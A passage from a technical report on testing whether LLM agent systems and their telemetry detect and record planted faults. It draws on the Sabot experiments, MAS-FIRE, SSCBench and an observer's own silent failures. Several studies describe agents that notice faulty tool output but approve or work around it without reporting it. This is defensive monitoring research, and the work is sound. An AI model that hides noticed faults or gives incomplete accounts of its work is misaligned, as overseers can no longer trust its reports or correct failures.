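- recovered, if the task still ended correctly.

A fault counts as detected only if the framework's own output contains a flag, as defined by the published rules. A language model also read the runs and judged whether any agent had noticed the fault, whether or not the output contained a flag.

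| Configuration | Noticed, according to the judge | Flagged | Correct answer, nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, default | 20.0% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| LangGraph, guardrail | 17.4% | 15.2% | 60.6% |
| CrewAI, default | 18.9% | 18.2% | 56.8% |
| CrewAI, guardrail | 22.2% | 21.4% | 53.2% |
| AutoGen, default | 24.6% | 21.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoGen, guardrail | 15.3% | 4.0% | 51.3% |

The median detection rate across the three frameworks was 16.7%. In every configuration, the most common outcome was a correct answer with no flag, which accounted for 51% to 61% of faults. Subtracting the detected faults and these unflagged correct answers from the total leaves the more worrying faults, which ended in a wrong answer with no flag. They made up about a quarter of the faults in the first five rows.

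Otterson concludes from the traces that the model often noticed a fault and worked around it without flagging it. The judge's verdicts give this only limited support. In the first five rows, the judge found signs of noticing in 17% to 25% of cases, at most four percentage points above the flagged share. For most of the correct but unflagged answers, then, the judge found no sign that an agent had noticed anything. Some of those faults may have changed information that the task didn't need, but the faulty tool still went unreported.

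### Reporting before ruling

In the second experiment, Otterson repeated the same tasks and faults with one new instruction. Before approving or rejecting anything, the reviewer had to report every inconsistency it had noticed and quote the conflicting values. He left out 75 faults that one configuration could not flag, so this experiment had 825 faulty runs, plus 150 clean ones. The median detection rate rose to 55.0%.

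| Configuration | First experiment, same faults | Second experiment, stricter count | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, default | 17.4% | 47.8% | 55.1% |
| LangGraph, guardrail | 15.1% | 48.6% | 54.9% |
| CrewAI, default | 18.2% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| CrewAI, guardrail | 21.4% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| AutoGen, default | 20.5% | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| AutoGen, guardrail | 8.3% | 55.6% | 73.6% |

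In one published run, a LangGraph system had to extract a surface measurement from a technical document. The correct value was 41.7 micrometres, but the document also mentioned an outdated value of 47.1, which the planted fault changed to 74.1 in the tool's reply. The system's reviewer approved the answer after reporting that one section gave "74.1 µm RMS", that the document also referred to a superseded "47.1 µm", and that a figure in the document supported the extracted 41.7.

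| Verdict on this run | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagged under the first experiment's rules | No |
| Flagged in the new report | Yes |
| System acted on the flag | No |
| Task ended correctly | Yes |

The number 74.1 was in the run only because of the fault, so the report is good evidence that the reviewer saw the altered text. The approval is weaker evidence of a bad decision, because the extracted value was right and rejecting it would have been a mistake. The tool needed a repair, and the reviewer's report was the only sign of this.

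Across the whole experiment, more reporting did not lead to more corrective action. With the new reports included, the share of faults that ended in a correct answer and no flag fell to 26.1%, but under the first experiment's rules, which ignore the reports, it was still 50.0%. The instruction also lowered the detection rate in one group of runs where the rate had been at its maximum, because some reviewers reported that the fault was absent and then approved the work. Otterson had predicted that this group would not get worse.

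A warning may change little if the agent isn't told how to respond. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) gave agents warnings about suspicious tool results, along with a list of tools for recovering. Without the list, the agents did no better than they did with no warning, and restoring the list restored the improvement. The returns assistant's reviewer might similarly need a second source to search, or permission to send the draft back.

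### Did the reviewers already know?

The rise from 16.7% to 55.0% may mean that the reviewers had been noticing these faults all along without reporting them, as Otterson believes, or that the instruction made them look harder. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the same instruction asked the reviewers both to pay attention to faults and to report them.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the tool call had succeeded. An added instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% for the two models that received it. In Sabot, the requirement to write down the conflicting values may have mattered more than the request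 to be careful. But the comparison is only partial, because Sabot gave its instruction to a reviewer, while these agents had to check results in the middle of their own task.

The same study hints that some agents work around faults without reporting them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The study judged noticing from what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a fault and tried something else without saying so counted as not noticing. This may explain part of the difference, although an agent can also change course for unrelated reasons. The reasoning models completed their tasks no more often than the ordinary models.

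### False matches and a downgraded model

A reviewer told to report every inconsistency will also report some in a clean run. Otterson therefore searched the reports from the 150 clean runs for text that would have counted as a detection. Depending on the fault type, he found it in 1.3% to 32.7% of them. The rate was highest for the type in the worked example, probably because documents like that one contained contradictions before anyone planted a fault.

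The average over the six fault types is 17%. The correction for accidental matches from the earlier section gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.17}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.46$$

The stricter count instead includes only reports that quote text that could not have been in the run without the fault. This lowers the rates in the first five rows to between 47.8% and 52.8%, still at least 30 percentage points above the first experiment. It also excludes reports that describe the fault correctly in other words, so Otterson recommends giving the two figures together.

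The experiment provides no evidence that reviewers' reports revealed the silent model downgrade. Reviewers produced a matching report in 24.5% of the runs with a weaker model and in 26.0% of the clean runs, where any match is false. The difference is −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to +4.0. This isn't surprising, because a weaker model can write a consistent answer, and a reviewer who reads only the answer can't tell which model wrote it. A team worried about this fault would do better to store the name of the model that replied and compare it with the one it requested.

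### What five repetitions can show

Otterson estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole repetitions. Each resample draws five repetitions from the original five, with replacement, and recalculates the result. The number of distinct resamples is

$$\binom{9}{5} = 126$$

so he could calculate every one instead of drawing at random. The 95% intervals are 15.6% to 17.8% for the first median and 52.3% to 58.0% for the second.

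These intervals are narrow because they cover only the variation between repetitions. All the repetitions used the same tasks, and a single model ran all the agent systems. A different model could well change the results by more than the intervals suggest. Detection rose in all five repetitions, but five is too few for the simplest test of direction. If the instruction had no effect, the chance that all five would move the same way is

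$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

which is just above the usual 5% threshold. The size of the rise is therefore more persuasive than its consistency. The differences between the five comparable configurations are too small to rank them.

Nobody outside the project appears to have repeated either experiment. A separate AI agent within the project wrote new scoring code and reproduced all 189 results it checked. This helps protect against arithmetic mistakes, but it can't show that another team would get the same behaviour from the same frameworks.

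### The AutoGen guardrail row

The last row of both tables comes from Magentic-One, a team of agents built on AutoGen. Its lead agent plans the work and makes a new plan when progress stalls. This design had no way to flag half of the 150 faults in the first experiment, so its highest possible score was 50%.

The 4.0% in the first table comes from six apparent detections out of 150 faults. In all six, the system made a new plan after a stall, which it also did in clean runs, so the true rate was close to zero. In the second table, the same six detections give a rate of 8.3% only because the exclusions leave 72 faults.

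The new instruction changed how Magentic-One worked even when nothing was wrong. In the first experiment, 3 of 25 clean runs stalled and produced a new plan, compared with 18 of 25 in the second. Counting these new plans as detections would give a rate of 84.7%, and leaving them out gives the 73.6% in the table. The 73.6% can't be compared directly with CrewAI's 53.6%, because the two figures cover different sets of faults and the test itself changed how Magentic-One behaved.

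This row also lowers the headline figure. Without it, AutoGen would no longer have the lowest combined rate of the three frameworks, and the first median would rise from 16.7% to about 20%. The second median would still be about 55%.

### MAS-FIRE and built-in fault tolerance

Otterson credits earlier work with measuring how often agent systems themselves detect planted faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their replies or misrouting their messages. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents can send an answer back for revision. In Camel, two agents cooperate to shop on a simulated website.

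Their robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. They also measured what happened along the way:

$$O = \frac{\text{tasks with a response to the fault}}{\text{all tasks with a fault}}$$

$$L = \frac{\text{tasks in which the response fixed the fault}}{\text{tasks with a response}}, \qquad S = \frac{\text{tasks that finally succeeded}}{\text{tasks with a response}}$$

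GPT-5 labelled the agents' behaviour from the logs, and its labels agreed closely with those of human readers. The first measure, $O$, counts a task if the system both detected something abnormal and responded, so it combines two verdicts that Sabot keeps separate.

It is also doubtful whether $O$ always measures detection. One planted fault, "Blind Trust", instructs an agent to accept whatever another agent tells it. The paper gives an $O$ of 100% for all three systems, yet MetaGPT and Camel then failed every task. Jia and colleagues explain the score by saying that a changed instruction always triggers a response at the prompt level. But the behaviours they list for this fault include accepting the wrong information completely, which doesn't suggest that the agent detected it. The 100% therefore can't be reliably compared with Sabot's 16.7%.

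When a fault produced a wrong or badly formed tool call, the systems responded in at least 85% of cases and always fixed the immediate error. Under Blind Trust, Table-Critic kept 70.61% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.32% with GPT-5. Jia and colleagues think GPT-5, the stronger model, obeyed the bad instruction more strictly. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

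The paper also argues that systems that can send work back for revision tolerate faults better. After planning faults, Table-Critic kept over 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept as little as 44%. The two systems did different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied what the later agents could see while keeping the task the same. In an exploratory comparison on 120 arithmetic problems, an inspector that could read the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points over one that saw only the previous agents' work. With two of the four models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. A reviewer apparently needs something independent to compare the work with, such as the figure in the document that Sabot's reviewer checked the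 number against.

MAS-FIRE also found that some agents recognised that their instructions were vague or contradictory but had no way to raise this with the user. Such an agent may guess, and its final answer may not mention the doubt.

Misrouted messages did the least damage in MAS-FIRE. The researchers could plant these faults only in MetaGPT, which kept over 93% of its successes. The messages were duplicated, sent in circles or sent to the wrong agents, and ordinary code can filter out such errors. Missing content is harder to spot. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped and damaged messages between agents, and 80.2% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing.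 Such a message can still be readable, so the agent that checks the evidence may accept it.

### Getting the report into the backend

Sabot and MAS-FIRE both test what an agent system reports during a run. The researchers read traces and logs they had collected themselves, and neither project tested whether a monitoring backend would have stored the same evidence.

In the 74.1 example, that evidence is one sentence in the reviewer's output. The reviewer's model call succeeded, so its span would have no error status. With its default settings, OpenTelemetry would not export the sentence either. An engineer searching the backend would therefore find a normal approval, even though the system would have detected the fault under Sabot's rules.

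A team can fix this by having the surrounding code copy each reported inconsistency into a separate log entry, with a warning level and the trace ID. To test the fix, the team can plant an altered value and search the backend for that entry. Before attaching an alert, it should also search for warnings from clean runs. If a third of those runs produce one, as happened with one of Sabot's fault types, it would be better to store every report and page an engineer only for some of them.

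## Does passing show that real failures would be recorded?

Suppose the returns assistant's team repairs its search tool, repeats the seeded test and finds a correct record of every planted fault. The team would like to conclude that the pipeline will also record the next real failure. That conclusion needs five assumptions on top of the test results:

1. The planted faults took effect at points that mattered to the agent's work.
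2. They resemble the failures that happen in real use.
3. The pipeline in the test behaves like the one in production.
4. The injector caused the faults but did not otherwise change the records.
5. Nothing that affects the records has changed since the test.

If the pipeline loses the record of one planted timeout, the claim that it records every timeout is false, however unusual that timeout was. A perfect score proves much less about whether real failures would be recorded, because any of the five assumptions may be wrong.

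### Did the fault matter to the agent?

An activation record shows that the stand-in database withheld its reply, but not that the assistant needed the reply. If the assistant ignores the search and answers from memory, the code that handles a missing reply may never run, and the test would then miss any gap in that code's logging.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of fault in simulated airline and retail customer service, with agents running on five models. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. In the main analysis, which covers the first run of each case with each model, the agent went on to use the affected information in 531 of 536 runs. Other teams may see a lower share, since the researchers kept only faults relevant to the agent's task.

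The main question was whether agents rely on false information after seeing evidence against it. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation, but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can discover this only by looking up the reservation again. It relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Of those 101 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17, saw it too late in 27, and never saw it in 57.

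Even a trace that stores everything the agent saw contains no sign of the failed update unless the agent looks up the reservation again. The table covers all 141 runs.

| Model | Saw the unchanged reservation before using the false report | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
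| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

All five models had the same tools and instructions. A team that ran its seeded test with GPT-5.6 Luna could conclude that its traces show failed updates, then lose that evidence by switching to DeepSeek-v4-pro. Even with GPT-5.6 Luna, the span for the update would probably still be marked "success", so a reader would have to compare two steps to find the failure.

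Testers should therefore note, for each activated fault, whether the agent used the affected information. The recording rate should still include every activated fault, because the pipeline ought to record them all, but testers can calculate a separate rate for the faults that affected the agent's work.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testers rely on the coupling effect, the idea that a test suite which catches simple faults will probably catch complex ones too. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes this as a foundational assumption that needs checking on real software. A similar assumption is fairly safe for telemetry once a span exists and has an error status, because the span then takes the same route whatever caused the error. It is much less safe for the instrumentation, which has to recognise each kind of failure. *An Empirical Study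 of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that conclusions may be misleading if planted faults behave very differently from real ones, and says that nobody had systematically compared the two for deep-learning software.

The choice of injector alone can change the result. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) used three injectors on the same 20 functions of Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines. One, ProFIPy, applies hand-written rules, and the other two are language models trained on real Python bugs.

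| Injector | Service crashed at start-up | Request reported success, but the result was unusable |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6 | 2 |

A crash at start-up is hard to miss, but a false success is likely to go unnoticed. A team that planted DeepSeek-Coder's faults might therefore record a much larger share of them than a team that planted ProFIPy's, even with the same logging. The study doesn't establish which mix is closest to real failures, and 20 functions are too few to rank the injectors.

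Some arithmetic shows how much depends on resemblance. Let $c$ be the share of real failures that resemble the planted ones, $r$ the recording rate for those, and $u$ the unknown recording rate for all the others. The recording rate for real failures is then

$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,u$$

If the test shows that $r$ is 100%, $R$ can still be anywhere between $c$ and 100%. For example, if 60% of real failures resemble the planted ones, a perfect score guarantees only that $R$ is at least 60%. Mills's method of estimating unseen faults avoids this uncertainty by assuming, in effect, that $u$ equals $r$.

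A team can increase $c$ by building its faults from past incidents. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does this for some of its test cases on data pipelines. It takes a repair from a public code repository and keeps it only if the problem occurs in the version before the repair and not in the version after. But people can only collect incidents that someone noticed, so silent failures will be rare in the collection.

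### Five criteria for a planted fault

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets five criteria for a defensible planted fault and applies them to its own data. Its faults are planted by editing stored traces of real runs, so the data test the people and programs that read traces, but not the pipeline that delivers them. The criteria are useful for testing both.

The first data set comes from 188 successful runs of coding agents. Each step that touches a file has a link to the previous step that touched that file. The injector either redirects a link to an older step, as if the agent had used an outdated version of the file, or deletes the link. The second comes from customer-service runs, where the injector replaces a value in a tool call and rebuilds all the links.

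| Criterion | Coding runs | Customer-service runs |
|---|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented kind of agent failure | Pass | Undetermined |
| No simple rule can find the fault from marks left by the editing | Fail | Undetermined |
| Faulty runs otherwise resemble clean ones | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The label doesn't depend on any detector | Pass | Pass |
| People have confirmed that it is a real fault | Not met | Not met |

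The coding runs failed because, in the clean data, every link led to the immediately preceding step on the same file. A rule that looked only for exceptions to this pattern found all 188 planted faults and flagged none of the 188 clean runs. A detector could therefore get a perfect score without checking whether any file was outdated.

Six checks for leftover marks in the customer-service runs found nothing significant. But Zhao and colleagues had shown for only three of the six that the check would detect such a mark, so they left the verdict open. They rightly give neither data set any weight as evidence about detectors.

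The same problem can arise in a recording test even when the span has no label. If the stand-in database always withholds its reply to the first request of a run, an alert rule could respond to the position of the call. One of the collections of agent configurations that Zhao and colleagues use has this flaw. The tool the agent needs is always first in the list, so a rule that flags every tool after the first finds all 510 unnecessary tools without a mistake. Testers should vary where in a run the fault occurs.

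A test can also change the system's behaviour without leaving a trace. For example, Sabot's reporting instruction made one agent system stall far more often, even in runs with no injected faults.

### A production observer tested by sabotage

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that passed its tests and then failed in ways those tests did not cover. The tool, called the observer, reads the digests and analyses that an LLM agent system sends to its user. It looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible content, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that a model had invented from captured error pages. The observer checks each document against five fixed rules. If a document triggers a rule, a language model judges it and must support its verdict with text from that document.

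Wu is an independent researcher who designed, owns and operates the system. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the observer and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study covers only one system, and the observer's builders also judged it. Their account of its failures is therefore more persuasive than that of its successes, though readers can check much of both in the public code.

The validation used six documents from past incidents, and the observer flagged all of them. The test program then disabled the rule that each case depended on and ran the case again, and the observer flagged none of them. This shows that the observer flagged the documents because of those rules. Wu had good reason to check this, having once found 67 automatic checks that had been running empty commands for months.

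The observer also correctly passed four harmless documents, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. It missed all four examples of failures for which it had no rule. Of 24 past incidents, three were fully within its reach and five were partly within it. The other 16 left nothing in the documents it reads. If real failures follow the same pattern, $c$ is at most a third.

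Wu wrote down the rules for the deployment before looking at the data. The observer first ran in shadow mode, where its verdicts appeared in reports but did not affect scores or alerts. Its first production run raised a false alarm about repeated star ratings, which Wu fixed that day, and it raised no alarms for the next 26 days. The observer then went into full use. Of the 14 days planned, 12 produced usable data, and the observer flagged nothing on those days.

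The observer raised no alarms, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is zero divided by zero. Wu reports it as undefined because the rules forbade presenting this as a success. Nobody noticed a failure of the relevant kind in those days either, so there may have been nothing to catch, or the observer may have been unable to catch it. Planting a harmless fabricated digest in production during that period would have helped to show which explanation was right.

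### Ten silent failures of the observer

By the end of the study, the observer had produced ten silent failures of its own.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The observer scanned three disabled jobs for five days and logged success | Its own report mentioned an outdated warning, which a person traced |
| It reported that an intact document was cut off, because it had read only the beginning | A person examined the document |
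| Preview runs saved their scores in the production record | Code audit |
| Automatic tests added invented failures to the production score history | Check of the data before full use |
| The program never loaded the setting that would take it out of shadow mode | Check of the switch before full use |
| Verdicts had no effect on scores, although the report said they did | Code audit on the first day of full use |
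| The judge's confidence that a document was clean appeared as confidence that it was faulty | The same audit |
| The program recorded "ok" even if it could not save its daily report | A similar audit |
| The observer twice accused a working mechanism of failing | A person doubted the report |
| Its list of failure statuses was out of date | Code audit |

According to Wu, the observer caught none of the ten during ordinary operation. An ordinary test would have passed in at least two of those cases.

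The verdicts had no effect on scores because of the order in which the code worked. In simplified form:

```
1. collect the day's problems in a list
2. write the scoring prompt from the list
3. add the observer's verdicts to the list
4. send the prompt and save the score
```

The verdicts were added to the list after the program had copied it into the prompt. The report labelled them as affecting the score, but the score was the same as in shadow mode. Correct code would also produce that score on a day without verdicts, so 12 such days could not have exposed the mistake. A seeded test could have exposed it at once. The tester plants a document that the observer is known to flag, checks that the verdict appears, and compares the day's score with that of a clean control. If the verdict appears but doesn't lower the score as it should, the system detects the problem but fails to respond to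 it.

In the other case, the observer counted a job as failed only if its status was one of three listed values. The jobs also wrote statuses that were not on the list, including one for unreadable output, which nine sources could produce. If all nine failed this way one morning, the observer would report no serious problem and record the day as clean in its history, while a separate watchdog would raise an alarm. A test that planted one of the three listed statuses would still pass.

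Wu's repair is a check that fails if the statuses the jobs can write differ from those the observer recognises. This is better than planting each missing status because it also covers statuses added later.

### Builders tune to known faults

If engineers adjust a pipeline until it records every planted fault, it may still be no better at recording other failures. The observer, for example, scored six out of six on known failures and none out of four on new ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) advises teams to check whether a detector was trained on the benchmark that scores it. The paper compared detectors of prompt injection (commands hidden in the text that agents read). Only PIGuard covered every group of attacks, and it had been trained on inputs from the BIPIA benchmark.

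A team can rotate the faults it injects, keep some of them secret from the people who write the instrumentation, and report recording rates separately for known and secret faults. If the monitoring records 98% of known faults and 70% of secret ones, the 70% is the better guide to how often it would record new failures.

Secret faults are of limited help. A fault stops being secret once the team investigates why its record was missing, so each one works properly only once. In a small team, the person who writes the instrumentation may also be the only person available to write the faults. Even an independent tester can plant only the faults they think of, so the secret faults and the ones the team knows about may leave out the same kind of failure.

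### Failures that nobody can plant

Some known failures are hard to cause on purpose, and failures no one has imagined are even harder. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that fabrication, where an agent makes something up, cannot be injected into a live run. The paper used a real episode instead.

A tester can get around part of this by testing properties of the pipeline that don't depend on the cause of a failure:

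- A record that was waiting in the collector survives a crash of the collector.
- Every tool call has either a result or a record that it never finished.
- Every error status that the code can write matches an alert rule.

If the pipeline keeps its records through a crash, it will probably keep them no matter which bug causes the crash. But an unknown failure that looks like a normal success, as the altered "thirty days" does, satisfies every item on the list.

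Comparing the logs with independent records can reveal losses without any planted fault. Suppose the supplier database counts 10,000 searches in a week and the backend holds 9,700 search spans. At least 300 spans are missing, but duplicates may hide further losses. If 400 spans went missing and 100 others arrived twice, the totals would still differ by 300. Matching the two records by request ID is better because it would show all 400.

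The team can also compare its telemetry with the model provider's bill, since the provider counts tokens independently. If the bill shows many more tokens than the spans do, spans may have been lost, or the library may have retried calls without recording the retries.

Wu found several failures in this way. According to one digest, 19 sources had been analysed, but four of them had never reached the model. For about five months, two jobs had saved notes that contained only a stray piece of a command. The program that stored the notes printed "recorded" and reported success each time, and it had stored 327 of them before someone noticed that a count which should have been positive was zero. Wu's own list of the observer's failures had eight entries until a comparison with the record of code changes revealed two more.

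If the team keeps 5% of traces, it should expect about 500 spans from 10,000 searches, but chance alone could move that figure by 43 in either direction, so a loss of less than about 9% would be hard to notice. A failure that stops a request before it leaves the agent is missing from both the span count and the independent count. The independent count, like an activation record, must bypass the collector.

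Most importantly, matching counts don't show that the records are correct. The false flight change produces one request, one reply and one span, so the counts match. To find it, a program has to compare each reported success with the reservation. De Rosa and colleagues run a similar check when they write data to a newly attached disk and read it back. This works well for actions that change stored data, but not for a wrong answer to an employee, which changes nothing that a program could look up.

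### Harmless faults in production

A test environment may have less traffic, shorter traces and fewer competing programs than production. Results may also apply only partly to a different system. When *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tried its monitors on another project's agents, the monitors' ranking carried over but the alarm setting did not.

Teams can therefore send some harmless, marked events through the production pipeline. Grafana Labs' *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary* describes a small program that does this for Loki, a log store. It sends artificial log lines to Loki and regularly queries for them to measure delays and detect missing lines.

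Loki Canary writes its own log lines, so it tests the log store but not the agent's instrumentation. To test both, the returns assistant's team could add a fake supplier to the production system and make every search for it time out. A scheduled question about this supplier would pass through the real tool code, sampler, redaction rules and backend.

Some faults are unsafe to inject in production. A team can't fill the production queue or kill a tool server that employees are using, but records disappear most often under those conditions. Marking test traces can also distort the result if a sampling rule keeps marked traces or a filter removes them.

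Artificial events can also contaminate the real records. The automatic tests in Wu's system ran on the production machine and added about three invented failures a day to the observer's score history for about two months. Anyone who used that history to judge the observer would have been counting test data. The team should store marked events exactly like real ones and exclude them only when calculating failure rates. It should also check periodically that the number of events excluded matches the number the test program sent.

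### When to repeat the test

A passed test describes the pipeline as it was on that day. Several kinds of change can make the result out of date.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Version of a telemetry or tool library | The new version handles errors, queues or unfinished spans differently | Every fault type, and the crash tests |
| Attribute names | The backend, a query or an alert rule still looks for the old name | An altered value, then a search for the stored text |
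| Sampling | The sampler discards traces that it used to keep | One fault in several hundred runs |
| Redaction | A new rule removes the evidence | A harmless marker in an error message and in a tool result |
| Backend | It requires other headers or recognises other names | Every fault type, after a positive control |
| Agent framework, model or instructions | The agent takes different steps, or the framework catches errors first | Every fault type, with the live model |

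Changes to the agent are easy to overlook because they don't seem to involve the monitoring. In another experiment with the false flight change, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again. Agents then did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. A small edit to a prompt or tool description could therefore remove the only evidence of a failure from the trace, even if the telemetry code stays the same.

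The test can also go out of date. Wu describes a weekly health check that passed for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one. Another check judged a report by comparing two counts, but the comparison became meaningless when the report's format changed. Four months later, the check discarded a correct report. An alert for a complete loss of the language model searched for a message the monitored program had never written. Its test still passed because the test was circular and supplied the message itself.

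Vendors may change a backend without telling their customers, so a team should also plant a few faults on a schedule. One fault a day will reveal a total loss of records by the next day. If the change loses only 5% of records, the first miss will take 20 days on average, or about two days with ten faults a day.
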